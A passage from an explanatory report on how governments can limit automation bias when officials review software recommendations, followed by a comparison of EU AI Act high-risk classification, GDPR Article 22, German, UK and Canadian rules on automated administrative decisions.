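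*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes earlier research finding that explanations do reduce blind trust when checking an answer is much easier than working it out. That may be why the default judgment assistant worked. Finding a missing document in a long file takes a while, but opening the cited page takes seconds. Queensland's staff had a similarly easy job when they looked at photos of drivers and rejected most of those the AI had sent them. A prosecutor reading a chatbot's argument for a murder charge has no comparably quick way to check it.

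### Deciding before seeing the answer

Agencies can also limit automation bias by having officials reach a preliminary decision before they see the software's recommendation. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this and similar designs in 2021 and found that they reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did. People liked these designs less, which suggests that an agency shouldn't choose its software by asking staff what they find convenient. Green also considers the approach promising, but he doubts that any design can fully solve the problem.

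Having officials write down a decision before they see the software's answer also leaves a record. If an official first writes "no fine" and changes it to "$500" after seeing the software's answer, a supervisor can see what the software changed and check whether the change was right. San Francisco's prosecutors produced a similar record when they made one decision on a redacted file and another on the full one.

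But it takes as long as deciding without software, so an agency with 100,000 cases could use it for the most serious ones and a random sample of the others. The sample would show how often officials and the software disagree when neither has influenced the other.

### Planting errors

The arithmetic depends on two rates that few agencies know. Agencies can estimate the first, the share of errors that reviewers fix, by planting some errors. Airport security already does this with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and tells screeners at once whether they spotted them.

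A benefits agency could do the same with altered case summaries. Suppose it plants 50 wrong refusals over a month and reviewers catch 10. That suggests they correct 20% of wrong refusals, though the true rate is probably between about 11% and 33%. If the tool errs in 10% of cases and reviewers overturn 5% of its correct results, they must correct more than 45% of its errors for review to reduce the total. A month's test could therefore show that review was adding errors, whereas a trial like Dane County's takes years.

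The planted cases have to be as hard to spot as real mistakes. A summary that gives the applicant's age as 212 is too obvious. A better test is a summary that leaves out a pay stub, because the reviewer has to open the file to notice. The agency also has to remove every planted case before it reaches a real family, and it should tell staff that the tests exist, but not which cases they are.

Planted errors don't measure the second rate, how often reviewers overturn correct results. To measure it, another official who hasn't seen the reviewer's decision has to recheck a sample of the overrides. If both rates are poor, the agency can give reviewers more time or better records and test again. If the rates are still poor, it should fix the software or stop using it, which Green would have had it consider before buying the software.

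## High-risk categories and automated-decision law outside the United States

Ben Green wants agencies to test both the software and the people who use it before relying on either. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires some of that testing, mostly by the companies that make the software. The Act seldom requires a person to make a decision, though Europe's data protection law often does, as do rules in Germany and Canada. The United Kingdom's Parliament relaxed a similar requirement in 2025.

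### How the EU classifies a system

The AI Act classifies a system by its intended purpose, meaning what its provider (usually the maker) designed it to do. *Annex III* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) lists specific uses in eight areas, such as employment and law enforcement, and a system intended for one of these uses is normally high-risk. A government may still use it, but the provider must test and document it and check the quality of its data. The deployer, the organization using the system, must monitor it and assign trained people to oversee it.

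The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state explicitly that adding a human reviewer doesn't change a system's classification, because it doesn't change what the system is for. Under the US federal test, by contrast, an official who independently checks the record can keep a use out of the high-impact category.

A provider can't avoid the high-risk label by splitting a system into parts. Suppose one program extracts the facts from a court claim, a second finds similar past cases and a third suggests wording for the judgment. The first might be harmless alone, but the European Commission would treat all three as one high-risk system if their combined output could materially influence the result.

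### Five areas of government work

The guidelines give dozens of examples. These are some of the closest to the decisions that US governments have reserved.

| Area | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | Ranks job applicants; assigns newly qualified teachers to public posts | Schedules interviews; improves the wording of a finished promotion report |
| Public benefits | Recommends whether to grant unemployment benefits; flags claims for possible fraud | Tells a case handler the applicant's age; chooses which office handles a claim |
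| Emergency dispatch | Alerts a call-taker to a possible life-threatening emergency | Transcribes a call; forecasts how a wildfire might spread |
| Law enforcement | Assesses whether a witness is credible; estimates whether a detainee will reoffend | Reads license plates; predicts where burglaries will happen |
| Justice | Drafts a judgment; selects precedents that fit the facts of a case | Transcribes a hearing; searches case law by keyword |

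The employment entry covers hiring, promotion, dismissal and the monitoring of staff. It excludes systems that employers use purely for medical or safety reasons, which makes fitness-for-duty systems harder to classify. Software that monitors police officers for fatigue to protect their health is outside the entry. But a European Commission page of employment examples lists software that tests the eyesight of would-be pilots as high-risk, because the result determines which flying jobs they can get. If a police department began using fatigue readings to evaluate officers' performance, its software would probably become high-risk too.

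The benefits entry covers approvals as well as refusals, so software that could only approve claims would still be high-risk. The Commission's reason is that an agency can later reclaim money it approved by mistake, as happened to people in Michigan during the pandemic. The entry also covers the kind of model that Dutch officials used to select childcare claims for review, even though officials made the decisions, because a flag can lead to delay, suspension or refusal. But it excludes tax relief, so a family could lose the same amount of money through a tax decision without this protection.

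The dispatch entry in Annex III would cover the Copenhagen software that alerted dispatchers to cardiac arrests. Ranking buildings for fire inspections or streets for repair doesn't seem to match any entry. Those rankings can do serious harm, but the list is exhaustive, so a national regulator can't add them.

For law enforcement, the Act lists five high-risk uses: estimating a person's risk of becoming a crime victim, detecting lies, evaluating the reliability of evidence, assessing a person's risk of offending, and profiling people during criminal investigations. Writing police reports isn't among them, so software that turns camera audio into a narrative might not count as high-risk, although the report can influence the charge. The software would be high-risk if it also assessed whether the witnesses were reliable.

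Charging recommendations are harder to classify. The justice entry covers software that helps a judicial authority apply the law to facts, but the guidelines generally treat prosecutors as law enforcement authorities. A program that recommended charges would be high-risk if it evaluated the reliability of evidence or profiled the suspect. If it only matched agreed facts to the criminal code, it might be high-risk when used by a judge but not when used by a prosecutor.

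Whether charging software counts as high-risk could vary by country. The guidelines allow some prosecutors to count as judicial authorities if they are independent enough, and suggest looking at EU court decisions on arrest warrants. In those cases, the court found that French prosecutors were independent enough to issue European warrants but German prosecutors were not, because ministers could give them instructions. The same software could therefore be high-risk in Paris but not in Berlin.

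### Exemptions for narrow and preparatory tasks

Article 6(3) exempts a system on the Annex III list if it is intended to do one of four things:

- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed
- detect patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- prepare for an assessment that someone else will make.

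Suppose an unemployment office buys software to organize its files. The software can sort pay stubs and letters into separate folders, remove exact duplicates, and show the official the relevant part of the law. But if it labels a letter "less useful," the label is a judgment about the evidence and may keep the official from reading the letter, so the software is no longer performing a narrow procedural task. If it recommends an answer to the claim, it isn't doing preparatory work, even if the official carefully checks the recommendation.

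This is a sensible place to draw the line because software can influence a decision before anyone makes it. The Commission also warns that software might fall under the justice entry if it selects the key arguments from a hearing transcript for a judge. A summary that left out a homeowner's repair permit would raise the same concern.

The exemptions never apply to a system that profiles people, meaning it uses personal data to evaluate things like their health, behavior or performance at work. Simply sorting people by age or height isn't necessarily profiling, but predicting who will commit fraud is.

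The main weakness is that providers assess their own systems. A company that wants to avoid compliance costs has a reason to describe its product as preparatory. It must still register an exempted system in an EU database, although Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* reports that a 2026 amendment reduced the information required.

### Human oversight and the two-person check

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

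These are good requirements, but they don't reserve individual decisions to humans. Article 14 would allow software to refuse 1,000 benefit claims overnight while a trained employee watches for problems and can stop it. Another law would have to require someone to read each claim.

The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as comparing a face in street video with a police database. Under Article 14(5), nobody may act on a match until at least two people with suitable training have separately verified and confirmed it. This requirement doesn't apply to checking that a traveler matches their passport photo.

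An example shows why the word "separately" matters. Suppose a system produces 100 false matches and each reviewer can catch 60% of them. The first reviewer leaves 40. If the second works independently and catches 60% of those, 16 remain. If the second sees the first one's approval and simply agrees, all 40 remain. The real benefit of independent review would probably be smaller than in this example, because even independent reviewers may make the same mistake when two people look very much alike.

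A second check also rejects more correct matches. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of them, about 10% will fail to get two approvals. That may be acceptable before an arrest, since police can look for other evidence. Yet EU or national law can exempt policing, migration and border control from the two-person requirement as disproportionate, even though a false match in these areas can lead to someone being detained.

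Even without a second reviewer, police may not base a decision with an adverse legal effect solely on a remote biometric match. This sole-basis test is one of the few places where the AI Act comes close to reserving a decision to human judgment. Another is the preamble's statement that final decision-making in courts "must remain a human-driven activity." Preambles help judges interpret EU law but don't create duties by themselves.

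### The delay until December 2027

Governments don't have to meet most of these duties yet. The high-risk rules for Annex III uses were due to apply from August 2, 2026. Days before that, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to December 2, 2027. The rules for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, will apply from August 2, 2028. The core requirements are unchanged, according to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*.

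Some systems already in use may have longer to comply. As passed in 2024, the Act gave public authorities until August 2030 to bring such systems into line, unless someone significantly changed the design sooner. An agency that buys benefits software shortly before the new start date could therefore use it for years before the duties apply.

The European Commission's guidance is also late. The Act called for it by February 2, 2026, but the Commission didn't publish a draft until May 19. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* reports that the Commission extended its consultation to July 23 and promised a final version by the end of the year. The guidelines won't be binding, though regulators will probably start from them. A provider classifying a charging tool today must work from a draft whose examples could still change.

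### When a score is the decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. This right applies whatever kind of software produced the decision.

A European version of Robodebt might not count as AI under the AI Act, because the Act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people, as Robodebt's software did. A debt that the same software issued without human involvement would still be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR.

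Under Article 22's three exceptions, an organization may automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorizes it and protects the person's rights. The third exception matters most for governments, because a legislature can authorize its own agencies to automate decisions. Dutch law, for example, broadly permits automated decisions without profiling when they are necessary for a public task. A separate EU directive has similar rules for police and prosecutors. In November 2025, the Commission proposed rewording Article 22, partly to make the contract exception easier to use.

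The word "solely" creates the same loophole as other sole-basis tests. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, warned that many of the risks are similar when a person nominally makes the decision, because that person may lack the time or skill to do more than approve the system's output. European data protection authorities had already advised that human oversight must be more than "a token gesture" and that the reviewer needs the authority to change the result.

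The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the loophole in December 2023. A bank had refused a loan to a person known as OQ after receiving a poor credit score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. OQ asked how the score was calculated. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the details secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

The court disagreed and held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to begin, carry out or end a contract. A low score almost always led the bank to refuse a consumer loan. The court reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, people would have trouble getting an explanation, because the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had produced the score.

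The reasoning could apply to a city that buys risk scores from a vendor and refuses housing to nearly everyone with a bad one. It is less clear how it applies when one agency both calculates the score and makes the decision, since SCHUFA and the bank were separate. The agency would have the information the bank lacked, but a clerk who always followed the score would add as little to the decision as the bank did.

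It is also hard to tell when someone draws strongly on a score. A high rate of agreement doesn't prove it, because the Dane County commissioner's decisions matched the bail assessment in most cases even when the commissioner hadn't seen it. A court would learn more from how often officials changed their minds after seeing a score, which few agencies record.

Requiring a human decision-maker doesn't guarantee a fair decision. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes a British medical school that built a program in the 1980s to sort applicants, using its staff's earlier choices as examples. The program discriminated against women and people from immigrant backgrounds because the staff had done so. Article 22 of the GDPR could have returned the decisions to the same staff. The AI Act's rules on data quality are better suited to this problem, though they would do nothing about the staff's own decisions.

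### Germany's line at discretion

Section 35a of Germany's administrative procedure act, in force since 2017, allows agencies to issue an official decision entirely by machine only if another law authorizes it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of judgment. Officials have a margin of judgment when they apply a vague standard and courts largely defer to their assessment, as when they grade a state exam or evaluate a civil servant's aptitude.

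This is close to Danielle Citron's advice to automate rules but not standards. It also requires the legislature to authorize automation openly, instead of leaving the choice to whoever buys the software. For instance, German law has permitted automated notices for the household fee that funds public broadcasting and automated decisions in online vehicle registration.

However, Section 35a separates decisions by whether they involve a choice, regardless of the harm they could cause. In Germany, the authority must revoke the license of any driver who reaches eight penalty points. Because the authority has no discretion, Section 35a would let the legislature authorize software to revoke the license, even though the driver could lose a job as a result. A person would still have to make a trivial decision if it involved a choice.

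Section 35a also does not specify how much a person involved in a decision must do. If a clerk signs what the software proposes, the software arguably hasn't issued the decision by itself, so the section would not apply.

The act's reach is narrower than it looks because other codes govern many of the decisions that people care about most. The act does not cover criminal prosecutions, regulatory fines (including most traffic fines) or social benefits. The social code allows fully automated decisions unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case, and it requires the agency to consider relevant facts from the claimant that the automated process would miss. A fruit packer who explained that she worked only during the harvest should benefit from that rule, as long as an official or the system noticed her explanation.

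### The UK's "meaningful human involvement"

After leaving the EU, the United Kingdom kept its own version of the GDPR, including Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that article with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision.

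The new wording makes it harder to rely on sign-off without review. Approving 200 refusals without opening a file shouldn't count as meaningful involvement. But the law doesn't specify how long a clerk must spend or what they must read, and ministers can make regulations declaring that particular kinds of involvement do or don't qualify.

The larger change is that the new articles generally allow significant automated decisions, which the old article generally prohibited, with listed exceptions. The organization must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and get a human to intervene. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records or ethnic origin, remain more tightly limited and generally need the person's explicit consent or a basis in law.

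The safeguards could help people who use them. But many people would probably never ask for a human, just as most New York drivers never contest their bus camera notices. An agency also has some incentive to claim that its clerks are meaningfully involved, because the new articles then don't require it to offer these safeguards.

Since 1998, British social security law has allowed a computer to make benefit decisions if an official is responsible for its operation. That official might not see any of the claims.

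Police and prosecutors follow a parallel set of rules. They can skip some of the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but must then reconsider the decision, with meaningful human involvement, as soon as reasonably practicable.

### Canada's four impact levels

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, last revised in June 2025, applies to federal departments that use software to make or support administrative decisions. A department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire about matters such as who the decision affects, how long the effects last and whether they are reversible. The answers produce a percentage score and an impact level.

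| Level | Score | Typical effects | Who may make the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little impact, brief and reversible | Software |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate impact, short-term and likely reversible | Software |
| III | 51–75% | High impact, lasting and hard to reverse | A person |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high impact, permanent and irreversible | A person |

Of all these rules, the directive comes closest to reserving decisions for people according to how harmful and reversible the effects are. It applies to simple formulas as well as machine learning. At levels III and IV, a person must make the final decision, not just oversee the software. The directive also requires notice, explanations and a way to challenge decisions, with stricter requirements at higher levels.

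If a department's safeguards earn at least 80% of the available points, the assessment reduces the system's impact score by 15%. A system that starts at 58% would drop to about 49%, moving from level III to level II. The department would then no longer need a person to make the final decision, even if the harm to someone wrongly refused was the same. Good testing reduces the chance of a mistake, so some credit is reasonable, but it would be safer not to let that credit remove the requirement for a human decision.

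Departments also complete the assessment themselves, although they have to publish it. Canada's immigration department rated its visitor visa software at level II. At that level the directive didn't require an officer to make every refusal, but the department chose to require it.

The directive is an internal government policy, not a statute, and it doesn't bind provinces or cities. Those governments issue parking tickets, employ most police officers and bring most criminal charges.

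### Is an officer's use of force an employment matter?

Software that searches body camera video for uses of force could fall under two entries in the AI Act. The employment entry covers monitoring and evaluating workers, and the law enforcement entry covers certain police uses. The Commission's guidelines contain no example of a use-of-force review, but they support placing an ordinary internal review under the employment entry.

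The guidelines treat monitoring staff as a high-risk use even if it doesn't affect pay or contracts. This monitoring may include checking whether workers follow workplace rules, and a police department's use-of-force policy is such a rule. Software that finds a clip of an officer firing a stun gun and sends it to her sergeant is therefore monitoring her behavior at work, even if the sergeant then reviews the clip. The exemption for preparatory tasks probably wouldn't apply, because evaluating an identifiable officer's conduct is a form of profiling.

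The law enforcement entry fits less well. It doesn't cover software that detects raised arms or a fighting stance without identifying anyone, and an internal inquiry into whether an officer broke department policy isn't a criminal investigation. The entry would apply if prosecutors investigated the officer for assault and used software to check whether her statement was consistent with the video, because that would be evaluating evidence. If a department used one product for both purposes, both entries would cover it.

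The employment entry has two exceptions that might apply. The first covers systems that an employer uses exclusively to meet an outside legal obligation. A department under a court order might claim this exception, but would lose it if it also used the results for discipline. The second covers systems that support workers and alert only the worker, so private coaching could qualify. Software that inferred an officer's anger from her voice could be banned altogether, because the Act prohibits emotion recognition at work except for medical or safety reasons.

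If reviewing police use of force counts as employment, officers get something like what the Long Beach union wanted. The AI Act requires an employer to inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. It doesn't require the employer to bargain with them, or to give the same notice to the man the officer shot with the stun gun.

### Does the AI Act cover a routine traffic fine?

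The EU AI Act almost certainly doesn't classify automated traffic fines as a high-risk use. The guidelines exclude license plate readers and systems that check for speeding, running red lights or using a phone while driving. They also exclude administrative offenses from the law enforcement entry. The benefits entry doesn't apply because a fine isn't a public benefit. New York's bus lane cameras would probably fall outside the high-risk category for the same reasons.

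A city can't always rely on calling an offense administrative, because European courts look at the nature of the offense and the severity of the penalty. In *Öztürk v. Germany* (1984), the European Court of Human Rights treated careless driving, punished with a fine of 60 marks, as a criminal offense for the purposes of the right to a fair trial. But the guidelines exclude traffic cameras because of their function, so treating the offense as criminal probably wouldn't make the cameras high-risk.

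The GDPR or the police directive may still cover the fine, since a fine creates a legal obligation to pay. European data protection authorities have used speeding fines based purely on camera evidence as an example of automated decision-making. But a national law can authorize such fines if it includes suitable safeguards. A system that isn't classified as high-risk under the AI Act could therefore issue thousands of mistaken tickets in a country where the law doesn't require anyone to look at the photos first.

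### Five uses under five sets of rules

The table applies these rules to five hypothetical uses:

- Software mails a €50 bus lane fine without anyone checking it.
- A prosecutor signs a charge that software recommended, after a brief look at the file.
- Software flags a clip of an officer using force, and a sergeant decides whether to open an inquiry.
- A police department removes an officer from the force mainly because software scored her as unfit.
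- Software refuses a claim for unemployment benefits without anyone checking it.

Several answers are interpretations that no court has tested, and other laws may add requirements. The GDPR rows also cover the parallel directive for police and prosecutors.

| Use | Rules | Covered? | Ground | Must a person decide? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera fine | EU AI Act | Not as high-risk | Guidelines exclude traffic cameras and administrative offenses | No |
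| | GDPR | Yes | Automated decision with a legal effect | Yes, unless a law authorizes automation |
| | Germany | Not by section 35a | Separate code covers regulatory fines | Section 35a doesn't settle it |
| | UK | Yes | Significant decision with no human involvement | No, but the driver can ask for a person |
| | Canada | No | Provinces and cities issue these fines | Not under the directive |
| Charging recommendation | EU AI Act | Probably | Law enforcement, if it evaluates evidence or profiles the suspect | No, but people must oversee the system |
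| | GDPR | Perhaps | Applies if the prosecutor's role is only nominal | Yes, unless a law authorizes automation |
| | Germany | Not by section 35a | Act excludes criminal prosecutions | Yes, under criminal procedure law |
| | UK | Perhaps | Applies if the prosecutor isn't meaningfully involved | Not usually under data law |
| | Canada | Usually not | Provincial prosecutors bring most charges | Not under the directive |
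| Flagged use of force | EU AI Act | Yes | Employment: monitors an officer's behavior | No, but people must oversee the system |
| | GDPR | Probably not | The flag alone has no significant effect | No |
| | Germany | No | The flag isn't a formal official decision | No |
| | UK | Probably not | The flag alone has no significant effect | No |
| | Canada | Perhaps, for federal police | Applies if the flag supports an administrative decision | At levels III and IV |
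| Fitness score | EU AI Act | Yes | Employment: evaluates an officer | No, but people must oversee the system |
| | GDPR | Probably | The department draws strongly on the score | Yes, unless an exception applies |
| | Germany | Yes | Judging aptitude involves a margin of judgment | Yes |
| | UK | Perhaps | Applies if nobody is meaningfully involved | Not always; stricter if it uses health data |
| | Canada | For federal officers | Supports a decision about an employee | At levels III and IV, which losing a job may well reach |
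| Benefit refusal | EU AI Act | Yes | Public benefits | No, but people must oversee the system |
| | GDPR | Yes | Automated decision with a significant effect | Yes, unless a law authorizes automation |
| | Germany | By the social code, not section 35a | Social code allows automated decisions | Only if the case gives a reason for it |
| | UK | Yes | Significant decision with no human involvement | No, but the claimant can ask for a person |
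| | Canada | Yes | Federal government runs unemployment insurance | At levels III and IV |
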